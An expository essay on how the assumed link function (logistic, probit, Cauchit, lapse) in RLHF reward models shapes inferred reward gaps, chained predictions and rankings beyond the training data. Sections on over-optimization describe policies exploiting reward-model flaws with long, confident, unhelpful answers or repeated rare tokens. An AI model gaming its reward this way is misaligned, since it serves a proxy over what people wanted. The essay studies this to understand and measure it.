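# How the Assumed Link Function Shapes Rewards Beyond the Training Data

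## Reward models, comparisons and the link function

A reward model assigns a single number to each response to a prompt. Developers fit it to human judgments so that the responses people prefer score higher. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model's behavior after its initial training on text. Good behavior in open-ended conversation is hard to write down as a rule, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. The reward model is trained on these choices to score any response, including those nobody has judged. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce text that scores well.

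Choices are binary but rewards are continuous, so the method needs a rule for how often a response with a reward 2 points higher should win. This rule, called the link function, is an assumption that gets little attention. It is an increasing function g that takes the reward gap (the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt) and returns the probability that a judge prefers the higher-scored one. Most reward models use the logistic link, but others are available.

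### From one judgment to a loss

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check newer sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. The record used for training contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not how much better the winner was.

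The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with a small addition. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common design: a linear layer reads the model's internal state at the last token of the response and outputs one number. The model scores the two responses separately, and subtracting the loser's score from the winner's gives the gap u. The link turns u into the probability that the model had assigned to the judgment the annotator actually made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

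loss = −log g(u), which for the logistic link g(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) equals log(1 + exp(−u)).

If the model scores both answers equally, it assigns the judgment a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the winner 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it puts the loser 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which seeks the rewards under which the recorded judgments were most probable. When only the linear layer is trained, this reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice developers usually train the whole network, most often for a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

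This recipe works with any increasing function g, not just the logistic, as long as g(−u) = 1 − g(u), so that the two responses' chances of winning add up to one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write the model in this general form and describe the link as encoding the noise in comparisons. Changing the link changes the loss, so the same judgments lead to different rewards.

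### Deriving the link from noisy judgment

The idea that noise determines the link goes back to Louis Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927. Suppose each response has a true value r, and the judge perceives that value plus a random error e. The judge picks A over B when

r_A + e_A > r_B + e_B, that is, when e_B − e_A < r_A − r_B.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the reward gap. The distribution function of a random quantity gives the probability that the quantity falls below a given number. The link is therefore the distribution function of the difference between the two errors, so choosing a distribution for the errors also determines the link.

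*Learning from Aggregate Observations* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) works through the three error distributions that matter here, including the Gaussian and the Cauchy. The difference of two independent Gaussian errors is also Gaussian, with the variances added, and this gives the probit link, the standard normal distribution function. The difference of two independent Cauchy errors is also Cauchy, with the scales added, and this gives the Cauchit link. The Cauchy distribution has a heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so very large perception errors stay fairly likely and the judge remains somewhat unreliable even when one response is far better.

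The logistic link takes one more step. It comes from Gumbel errors, whose distribution function is exp(−exp(−z)), a skewed curve that statisticians also use for the largest of many random draws. The chance that A wins is the density of A's perceived value at x, times the chance that B's perceived value lies below x, integrated over all x:

∫ exp(r_A − x) · exp(−exp(−x) · [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]) dx.

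Substituting t = exp(−x) leaves the integral of a simple exponential, which equals exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), the logistic function of the reward gap r_A − r_B.

| Error in each perceived value | Difference of the errors | Link g(u) | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, scale 1 | Logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−u)) | Logistic (Bradley-Terry model) |
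| Gaussian, variance 1/2 | Standard normal | standard normal distribution function | Probit (Thurstone model) |
| Cauchy, scale 1/2 | Standard Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(u)/π | Cauchit |

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the logistic model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and gave it its name. Its derivation from extreme-value distributions such as the Gumbel came only in the 1960s. Other assumptions lead to the same formula. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that it follows if the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Zhang and colleagues derive it from exponentially distributed values, without Gumbel variables. Because such different assumptions produce the same formula, a good fit of the logistic link to some data is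 little evidence of how a judge reaches a decision.

Hamilton and colleagues also report that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar in practice. This is reassuring when the goal is to rank the items in a data set, but less so for reward modeling, because a reward model has to score responses outside the data set.

A preference rate, the share of judgments in which one response wins over another, can reflect inconsistency within each judge or disagreement between judges. A rate of 80 percent could come from judges who all lean the same way but waver, or from a population in which four in five people firmly prefer one response and the rest firmly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a shared truth. Because both populations produce the same rate, the inverse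 link, which turns a preference rate back into a reward gap, assigns them the same gap.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and the loss depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore changes no probability. So a reward of 3 on a coding question and 1 on a medical question do not show that the coding answer was better. Any comparability across prompts comes from the network sharing parameters between them, and no judgment in the data tests it. Researchers who need a common zero have to impose one, for example by shifting the rewards so that the starting model's responses average 0.

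Comparisons don't determine the unit of reward either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models the judge's errors as Gumbel noise with a free scale τ, which makes the preference probability a logistic function of the reward gap divided by τ. Doubling both τ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore distinguish large rewards with a large τ from small rewards with a small τ, so the modeler has to choose the scale. Setting it to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains. With the standard forms in the table, a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a preference rate of 73 percent under the logistic link, 84 percent under the probit and 75 percent under the Cauchit.

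Part of that disagreement is only a difference in units, like inches and centimeters. Rescaling the rewards can make any two of these links agree at one chosen gap, but not at every gap, because the curves have different shapes. The difference in shape that remains after rescaling is what matters for the rest of the subject.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much error a badly chosen unit can cause. They trained models on pairwise orderings of numerical targets whose true values they knew, then measured the error after allowing any constant shift but no rescaling. On a data set about airfoils, boosted decision trees had an error variance of 47.5 when fitted under the Gumbel assumption and 6.2 under the Gaussian assumption. Trees trained directly on the true values reached 3.8. Because the measure does not correct for a wrong unit, the difference between the two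 assumptions reflects the scale of the noise as well as its shape.

The noise can also differ between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a Gaussian model in which the network predicts a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. If the errors are independent, the preference probability depends on the gap in mean reward divided by the pair's combined standard deviation. An 80 percent probability can therefore reflect a small gap between two responses that judges assess consistently, or a large gap between two that they find hard to assess.

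### What the scores are for

Developers put a finished reward model to work in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N: sample N responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest reward. The other is to retrain the language model so that high-reward responses become more probable. In this context the language model is called a policy, since it assigns a probability to each possible response, and the version before preference optimization is the reference policy. Retraining on reward alone tends to go wrong, because the policy can drift into text that exploits flaws in the reward model. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

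expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy's, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Lambert describes this penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Best-of-N also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats (the unit under natural logarithms) for N = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to put RL and best-of-N on one axis.

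The arbitrary constant for each prompt does not affect best-of-N or KL-penalized optimization, because it shifts the rewards of all candidates equally. The arbitrary unit does not affect best-of-N either, since only the order of the rewards matters there. But the KL penalty is weighed against reward, so the size of the gaps between rewards affects the result of KL-penalized optimization.

Both methods also lead to responses outside the labeled data. Halpern and colleagues stress that the space of possible responses is effectively unlimited, while the labeled comparisons cover a sparse set of them. A response unlike those in the comparisons is out-of-distribution. No annotator's judgment applies to it directly, so its reward is an extrapolation.

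When the reward model extrapolates wrongly, optimizing against it can lead to over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but that reward no longer matches what people wanted. Typical symptoms are long, confident-sounding answers that don't help anyone, or rare tokens repeated because the reward model scores them highly.

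### The gold-reward-model design

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing true quality at every stage of training, and collecting fresh human judgments for each stage is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a design that later experiments have often reused. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. This "gold" model replaced the human annotators and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of the labeled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

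The gold score rose and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-N, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This formula peaks at d = α/(2β). Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). The coefficients α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended N to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

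The labels are the design's weak point for studying link functions. The gold model always picks the response with the higher score, so its choices have no noise and none of the three noise distributions describes them. A narrow win also gets the same label as a large one. Gao and colleagues knew that such labels would leave the proxies miscalibrated, so they afterwards rescaled the proxy scores against soft labels, which record the gold model's confidence.

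Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used both noiseless labels and labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, and trained the proxies with the logistic loss in both conditions. The random draws reversed about a third of the labels and made the logistic link correct by construction. Both conditions help in studying over-optimization, but neither can show which link suits human judges.

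The usual link functions nearly coincide on pairs of similar quality once their units match, so the choice of link would hardly matter if reward models only had to rank such pairs. But the links may disagree on pairs where one response is much better. Best-of-N and KL-penalized training both favor responses that score far above the rest, and for those responses the reward may depend as much on the assumed link as on the annotators' judgments. The open question is how large that influence is and whether it makes over-optimization better or worse.

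## The reward gaps and unseen comparisons that each link implies

Suppose 99 of 100 judges prefer one response to another. The reward gap inferred from that rate depends heavily on which link the modeler chose. Comparing the links requires a common unit. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, set the unit so that a preference rate of 75 percent, midway between guessing and certainty, means a gap of 1. With that unit, the inverse links for a preference rate p are:

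- logistic: u = log(p/(1 − p)) / log 3
- probit: u = z(p) / 0.6745, where a standard normal variable falls below z(p) with probability p
- Cauchit: u = tan(π(p − 1/2))

| Preference rate | Logistic gap | Probit gap | Cauchit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 3.08 |
| 95% | 2.68 | 2.44 | 6.31 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 | 318 |

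The table contains only calculated values and no data about judges. Between 75 and 90 percent, the logistic and probit gaps stay within about 5 percent of each other. At 99.9 percent, the logistic gap is 37 percent larger than the probit gap, and the Cauchit gap is about 50 times the logistic gap.

The columns diverge because the links imply different reward gaps when upsets (wins for the worse response) are rare. Each time upsets become ten times rarer, the logistic gap grows by about 2.1, the probit gap grows by a smaller amount than the time before, and the Cauchit gap becomes about ten times larger. In any unit, the gap for a 99 percent preference is 2.09 times the gap for a 90 percent preference under the logistic link, 1.82 times under the probit and 10.3 times under the Cauchit.

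People often choose a link for reasons unrelated to its tails, which determine how large a reward gap a 99 percent preference implies. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences between the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models minor and the choice between them a matter of preference. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they recommend the method only for pairs close enough in quality that observers vary in their answers. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which presents a system for matching users with language models, adopts the probit because it combines easily with Gaussian process priors and gives usable uncertainty estimates.

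### Reading the links in the other direction

At a gap of 4, the better response wins 98.8 percent of the time under the logistic link, 99.7 percent under the probit and 92.2 percent under the Cauchit. The Cauchit gives the lowest win probability at this gap, although it has the largest gaps in the table.

Both facts follow from the heavy tail. At a gap of 4, a judge with Cauchy errors still picks the worse response about once in 13 comparisons, against once in 82 with the logistic link and once in 287 with the probit. Because errors remain fairly common even at large gaps, the Cauchy link implies an extremely large reward gap when a judge picks the same response 99 times in 100.

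### The links in between

Student-t distributions give links between the Cauchit and the probit. Their degrees of freedom set how heavy the tails are. One degree of freedom gives the Cauchy distribution, and a large number gives nearly the normal distribution. A member of this family also closely approximates the logistic. *A New Class of Flexible Link Functions with Application to Species Co-occurrence* (Jiang, Dey and colleagues, 2013) cites two candidates from earlier work, 8 degrees of freedom and 9, the value at which the kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) equals the logistic's.

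A Student-t link with 8 degrees of freedom gives gaps of 1.98, 4.10 and 6.37 at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent, close to the logistic column. The two links diverge at larger gaps because a Student-t tail shrinks only as a power of the gap. At one upset in a million, the gap is 17.1, against 12.6 for the logistic. With 3 degrees of freedom, the divergence starts much earlier, and the gaps at 90, 99 and 99.9 percent are 2.14, 5.94 and 13.4.

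*Paired Comparisons Modeling using t-Distribution with Bayesian Analysis* (Ali and Aslam, 2020) fitted several of these links to the same citation counts among four statistics journals, treating each citation as a win for the cited journal. The estimated gap between the top and bottom journals was 5.60 with 1 degree of freedom and 1.89 with 30. Part of the difference comes from units, but on the 75 percent scale the gaps are still 5.60 and 2.76.

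The fitted preference rates for that pair were much closer, at 94.4 and 96.6 percent, and the observed rate was 94.2 percent. Every link ranked the journals in the same order. In the fits with a uniform prior, a goodness-of-fit test rejected neither extreme at the 5 percent level. The choice of tail thus doubled the distance between the two journals but barely changed how the model described the citation patterns.

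### Small errors in large preference rates

Inverse links also magnify errors in the rates. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make a related objection to the logistic link, that a small increase in a rate already near 100 percent counts as much as a large increase around 50 percent. Moving from 50 to 75 percent adds about 1 to the gap, as does moving from 99 to 99.66 percent.

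The Cauchit makes this stretching far worse, since 0.03 points are enough, compared with 0.87 for the probit. Bending the curve the other way would require tails lighter than the logistic's, and even the normal distribution's lighter tails only reduce the stretching.

Sampling noise easily produces errors of this size. If one judge in 100 changes sides and the count falls from 99 to 98, the logistic gap drops from 4.18 to 3.54 and the probit gap from 3.45 to 3.04, while the Cauchit gap halves from 31.8 to 15.9.

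*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives an error bound for logistic reward gaps with p(1 − p) in the denominator, which is 25 times smaller when p is 99 percent than when it is 50 percent. The paper concludes that comparisons should pair responses relatively close in reward. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk give the same advice from practice, suggesting that comparisons with obvious results be left out because they contribute little. Following this advice protects the estimates, but well-designed data then contain few of the lopsided pairs on which the links differ most.

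### When every judge agrees

The table has no row for a preference rate of 100 percent because all these links rise toward 1 without reaching it, so no finite gap makes a choice certain. Maximum likelihood also gives no finite estimate of the gap when one response wins all n of its comparisons with another and neither appears anywhere else. The likelihood is then g(u) raised to the power n, which keeps increasing with u, so a larger gap always fits better. This is true even of heavy-tailed links, though their fit improves more slowly. The only exception would be a link that reached 1 at some finite gap, which would fit that gap and every larger one equally well.

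*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) fits a Bradley-Terry model to 262 NBA games from the start of the 2014–2015 season. The Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games in that period, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the team's strength is minus infinity.

Standard software estimated the 76ers' strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. A routine significance test with these numbers gives no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who won 13 of their 17 games. The other teams had finite estimates because their wins and losses limited how far apart the model could place them.

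Unanimous judgments put a lower bound on the reward gap but no upper bound. If the true preference rate were 90.5 percent, 30 wins out of 30 would still occur one time in 20. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true rate of 80 percent can easily look like 100 percent in a small sample. At that rate, three judges would all agree on the better response 51 percent of the time. With a single judgment per pair, every pair is unanimous, so something outside the pair has to keep its gap finite.

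Other comparisons can keep the reward gap for a unanimous pair finite, and so can a penalty on large rewards. Kosmidis and Firth prove that a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard statistical prior, always gives finite estimates for the logistic, probit and Cauchit links. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models whose predicted preference probabilities converge to 1, and adds a regularization term that moves the optimum back to a finite gap. The size of the gap for a unanimous pair then depends on the penalty as well as the judgments. How far ordinary training widens these gaps depends on the optimizer.

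Simpler repairs introduce their own errors. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with known quality scores and probit noise. Plain maximum likelihood overstated the distances between items because unanimous pairs pushed their estimated scores further apart. Discarding the unanimous pairs understated the distances, since the items in them tend to be truly far apart. A prior that favored moderate distances reduced the bias.

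### Allowing for careless answers

The links so far assume that errors vanish as the reward gap grows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argued that people have a constant probability of error even when the difference in reward is extreme, so they assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. They trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds, and anyone working at that speed will sometimes press the wrong key.

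This share is the lapse rate, written ε. A random answer favors the better response half of the time, so the preference rate becomes

p = (1 − ε) · g(u) + ε/2.

Solving for the gap means removing the random answers first and then applying the ordinary inverse link:

u = g⁻¹((p − ε/2) / (1 − ε)).

Under the standard logistic link, a preference rate of 90 percent implies a reward gap of log 9, or 2.20, if there are no lapses. With a 10 percent lapse rate, the attentive judges must have preferred the better response 0.85/0.9 = 94.4 percent of the time, so the gap is log 17, or 2.83. Some of that increase is again only a change of unit. If both versions are rescaled so that a 75 percent preference rate corresponds to a gap of 1, the gaps are 2.00 and 2.26.

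The change in shape is clearer near the lapse model's ceiling of 95 percent. At 94 percent, the gaps on that scale are 2.50 and 3.58. The model can approach 95 percent but not reach it, because attentive answers contribute at most 90 percentage points of agreement and half of the random answers add another 5. So no finite gap produces a rate of 95 percent or more. If 99 of 100 judges agree, maximum likelihood on that pair alone sends the gap to infinity, as it would for 100 out of 100.

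A lapse rate therefore lowers the preference rate at which the implied reward gap becomes infinite. It does reduce the effect of an occasional upset at a very large gap on the fitted model, which is why it was added. But it also makes the reward gaps inferred from observed rates larger and leaves more pairs with no finite gap.

The value of ε also matters, and the 10 percent figure is a convention with no published derivation. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues do not explain how they chose it. A variant of that paper's own preference models uses the same formula but fits the lapse rate ε to the data with cross-validation.

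Papers also define the error rate differently. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, simulates teachers' mistakes by flipping their answers with probability e. The preference rate is then (1 − e) · g(u) + e · (1 − g(u)), which simplifies to (1 − 2e) · g(u) + e. This is equivalent to a lapse rate of 2e, because half of all random answers are right. The 10 percent lapse rate of Christiano and colleagues corresponds to flipping 5 percent of answers, and someone who confused the two definitions would put the ceiling at 90 percent instead of 95.

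### Predicting comparisons nobody made

A link also determines preference rates for pairs that no judge has seen. Let A, B and C be three responses to the same prompt, and suppose the data give a rate for A against B and another for B against C. Rewards are single numbers, so the gaps add up:

r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C).

The inverse link supplies each gap on the right, and the link turns their sum back into a probability. The result is a chaining rule:

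p(A over C) = g(g⁻¹(p(A over B)) + g⁻¹(p(B over C))).

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, state this rule for any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1. The unit of reward cancels out, so predictions for unseen pairs depend only on the link's shape. For the logistic link, the rule reduces to multiplying odds, the property I. J. Good used to derive the Bradley-Terry model.

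If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 98.8 percent of the time. The probit predicts 99.5 percent and the Cauchit 94.9 percent. A logistic link with a 10 percent lapse rate gives 94.7 percent, almost the same as the Cauchit, although only the lapse model puts a ceiling below 100 percent on the win probability.

The predictions differ much more when the steps are larger. If A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 99 percent of the time, C should beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons under the logistic link, once in 610,000 under the probit and once in 200 under the Cauchit. The Cauchit rate is so high because a Cauchy tail falls slowly, and doubling a large gap only halves the upset rate.

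Chaining can also put a finite value on a unanimous result. An invented example in Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk has three items, with 30 judgments for each pair. The second item beats the first 27 times, the third beats the second 23 times, and the third beats the first all 30 times. Inverting the probit link pair by pair gives gaps of 1.90, 1.08 and infinity. (The paper prints 2.72 for the first, which does not match its own formula.)

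The two finite gaps add up to 2.98, which implies that the third item beats the first 97.8 percent of the time. At that rate it would win all 30 comparisons about half the time, so a finite gap can explain the unanimous result. By the same calculation, the probability of winning all 30 is 37 percent under the logistic link and 10 percent under the Cauchit. The third comparison closes a loop, and closed loops are what allow data to favor one link over another.

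Under any link of this kind, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. People sometimes have circular preferences, for instance when different qualities decide different comparisons. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that their results do not apply to such preferences. Changing the link does not help, because no set of rewards with one number per option can reproduce a cycle.

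### How the links can reverse a ranking

For a single pair, every link gives the higher reward to the response that wins more often, but the size of the gap can depend on the link. If judges have not compared two responses directly, the choice of link can also change which one gets the higher reward.

Take four responses to one prompt and three known preference rates. A beats X 99 percent of the time, B beats Y 90 percent of the time, and Y beats X 90 percent of the time. Nobody has compared A with B. Fixing the reward of X at 0 determines all the others:

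| | Logistic | Probit | Cauchit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of Y | 2.00 | 1.90 | 3.08 |
| Reward of B | 4.00 | 3.80 | 6.16 |
| Reward of A | 4.18 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

The logistic link ranks A slightly above B, the probit ranks B above A, and the Cauchit makes A almost certain to win. Rescaling the rewards cannot remove this disagreement, because multiplying them all by a positive number keeps their order.

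The reversal depends on how many steps with a 90 percent win rate equal one step with a 99 percent win rate. B sits two 90 percent steps above X, while A sits one 99 percent step above it. Under the logistic link, the 99 percent step is worth 2.09 of the smaller steps, so A ranks just ahead of B, though a third 90 percent step would put B first. Under the probit link, it is worth only 1.82, so B ranks first. Under the Cauchit link, it is worth 10.3, so B would need eleven 90 percent steps to overtake A.

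The data do not favor any of these answers. With three independent gaps, each link can reproduce the three rates exactly, so all three links reach the same likelihood. More judgments of the same three pairs would not separate them either, because they would only confirm the rates of 99, 90 and 90 percent.

A direct comparison of A with B would settle the ranking, and a comparison of B with X would at least help identify the link, because the predicted rates are 98.8, 99.5 and 94.9 percent. With ε at 10 percent, the lapse model cannot reproduce the 99 percent rate, so it is excluded. Finding out which link people actually follow requires data with such loops.

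This configuration could arise without anyone designing it. When labeling the data, judges might compare one good response with a very poor one, and another good response only with a decent one. Best-of-N would then return A or B depending on the link, even though judges had never compared the two.

### Sensitivity to rates near 0 or 1

Chained predictions can be fragile even when everyone agrees on the link. Write x for the gap between A and B, and y for the gap between B and C. A small change in the rate for A over B changes the predicted rate for A over C by a factor of

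g′(x + y) / g′(x),

where g′ is the slope of the link. Links are steep near a gap of zero and almost flat at large gaps. The factor is therefore large when A and C both beat B by a wide margin, so that x is large and y nearly cancels it.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity has no upper limit. For any number M, they find preference rates at which the predicted rate changes more than M times as fast as the known one. Their proof keeps x + y fixed as x grows, so each value of x needs a different rate for B over C.

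The theorem as they word it is stronger. It fixes the rate for B over C and requires the sensitivity to exceed M for every rate of A over B close enough to 1. That version holds for the logistic and probit links but fails for the Cauchit, whose slope changes so slowly far out that the factor returns to 1. The table below fixes B's rate against C at 2 percent:

| Rate of A over B | Logistic factor | Probit factor | Cauchit factor |
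|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 12.8 | 8.2 | 254 |
| 99% | 22.4 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| 99.99% | 48.5 | 252 | 1.01 |

The Cauchit link is extremely sensitive at 98 percent, where the two leads cancel, but has low sensitivity at almost all higher percentages. The probit's sensitivity grows without limit, while the logistic's levels off at 49. A heavy tail therefore shifts the region of high sensitivity without eliminating it.

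Xu and Kankanhalli illustrate the problem by comparing two reward models trained on the same data, in which A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 2 percent of the time. Small differences in training lead one model to learn a probability of 0.9999 for A over B and the other 0.9801, while both learn 0.02 for B over C. The models would look almost identical on the training pairs.

For A over C, however, the logistic rule gives 0.995 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. The paper prints 0.96 for the first, and later 0.95 for the same case, but its formula gives 0.995. The error makes the paper's point look slightly weaker than it is. The two predictions are about 0.95 and 0.50 with the probit, and 0.9999 and 0.53 with the Cauchit. So under all three links, the first model predicts a strong preference for A over C, while the second predicts a nearly even choice.

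Telling the two rates apart would take many judgments. If the true rate were 0.9801, A would still win 100 comparisons in a row 13 percent of the time. Asking a few people to compare A with C would take far less effort.

For the logistic link, Xu and Kankanhalli calculate the share of all possible pairs of known rates at which the sensitivity exceeds a given level. Their formula gives 7.4 percent for a factor above 2 and 0.3 percent for a factor above 10. These shares are based on all combinations of rates being equally likely, but the sensitive combinations all involve at least one lopsided preference, so a data set that mostly compares good responses with bad ones would fall into the sensitive region more often.

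Xu and Kankanhalli describe a trade-off in which developers can either represent very strong preferences and accept the fragility, or weaken those preferences to gain robustness. They suggest the fragility may be acceptable for a model that only suppresses unsafe behavior in a narrow domain, but less so for a general-purpose model.

They also looked for the effect in a trained language model. They built data sets of stated preferences among dogs, cats and birds, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits the policy itself to comparisons under the logistic link. In each data set, the first animal beat the second 99 percent of the time. The rate at which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. After training, they asked the model 200 times whether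 it preferred the first or the third.

Under the chaining rule, the first animal should beat the third 0 percent of the time if the second never beats the third, 84 percent if the second beats the third 5 percent of the time, and 92 percent if it does so 10 percent of the time. The trained models did swing from almost never choosing the first animal to almost always choosing it after comparatively small changes in the data. But some of the large swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts high sensitivity.

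Xu and Kankanhalli suspect biases in the language model and optimization difficulties, but leave the explanation to later work. The experiment is good evidence that strong preferences in the training data can flip a preference absent from that data. It is weaker evidence that the flip follows the logistic curve. Every run used the logistic loss, so the experiment cannot show whether another link would have produced a different result.

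## Which link real comparisons follow when one side is much better

In principle, data can be used to tell links apart, because the links predict different results for A against C given the results for A against B and B against C. In practice this is hard. Statisticians have compared logistic and probit fits since the 1960s and have mostly found little difference between them.

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) placed both models in one family by treating a comparison as a contest for points. Suppose two competitors score at random moments, each at a steady average rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time each needs to score r points follows a gamma distribution, so a competitor's chance of winning is the chance that its gamma variable is smaller than the other's.

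With r = 1, this gives the Bradley-Terry model (the logistic link), and a competitor who scores twice as fast wins two-thirds of the time. In a race to 5 points, luck averages out more and the same competitor wins 86 percent of the time. As r grows, Stern's family approaches the Thurstone model (the probit link). No member of the family has a heavy tail, so it doesn't include the Cauchit link. Even as r shrinks toward zero, the chance of an upset falls exponentially with the reward gap, which here is the difference in log scoring rates.

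Stern returned to the subject in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). Hamilton and colleagues cite that paper and a 1967 study by Elizabeth Chambers and David Cox for the similarity of logistic and probit fits. According to Giles's *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (2016), Chambers and Cox took the logistic model as the null hypothesis and looked for the most powerful test against the probit, then swapped the two. In their simulations, the tests needed relatively large samples to have much power.

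Giles also summarizes a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi, who tried five standard criteria for choosing between the two models. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common. When one outcome was more common, two of the five worked, but only with samples of at least 1,000.

*On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) quotes at length a broader objection from William Feller. Researchers had fitted logistic curves to the growth of many things, from bacterial colonies to railroads, and taken the good fits as evidence of a law. Feller replied that normal and Cauchy curves fitted the same data equally well or better.

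Gündüz and Fokoué agree that the links are largely interchangeable, but one of their simulations shows that a sample can easily miss differences in the tails. They generated data from a Cauchit model and found that the logistic and probit coefficients were almost perfectly proportional. The true probabilities in that simulation ranged only from 50 to 65 percent, where all the links look alike.

Without evidence for a particular link, people use a default. Zorn (2016), in *Four Reasons To Use Logit*, argues that the logistic model is the most conservative choice when theory doesn't favor any error distribution, because it maximizes entropy (roughly, it assumes the least beyond the data). That is a reasonable way to pick a default, but it isn't evidence of how often judges choose a much worse response.

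### Why the links are hard to tell apart

The links differ on lopsided pairs, but the better side wins almost every time under any of them, so each judgment provides little evidence about which link is right.

To see how this limits the data, suppose A beats B and B beats C at the same known rate, and the logistic link is correct. The chaining rule then gives each link's prediction of how often A beats C. The last two columns show how many judgments of A against C are needed, on average, for the likelihood to favor the logistic link over its rival by 20 to 1.

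| Rate in both known pairs | Logistic prediction for A over C | Judgments needed against the probit | Judgments needed against the Cauchit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 560,000 | 16,000 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 1,800 | 180 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 870 | 130 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 9,300 | 660 |

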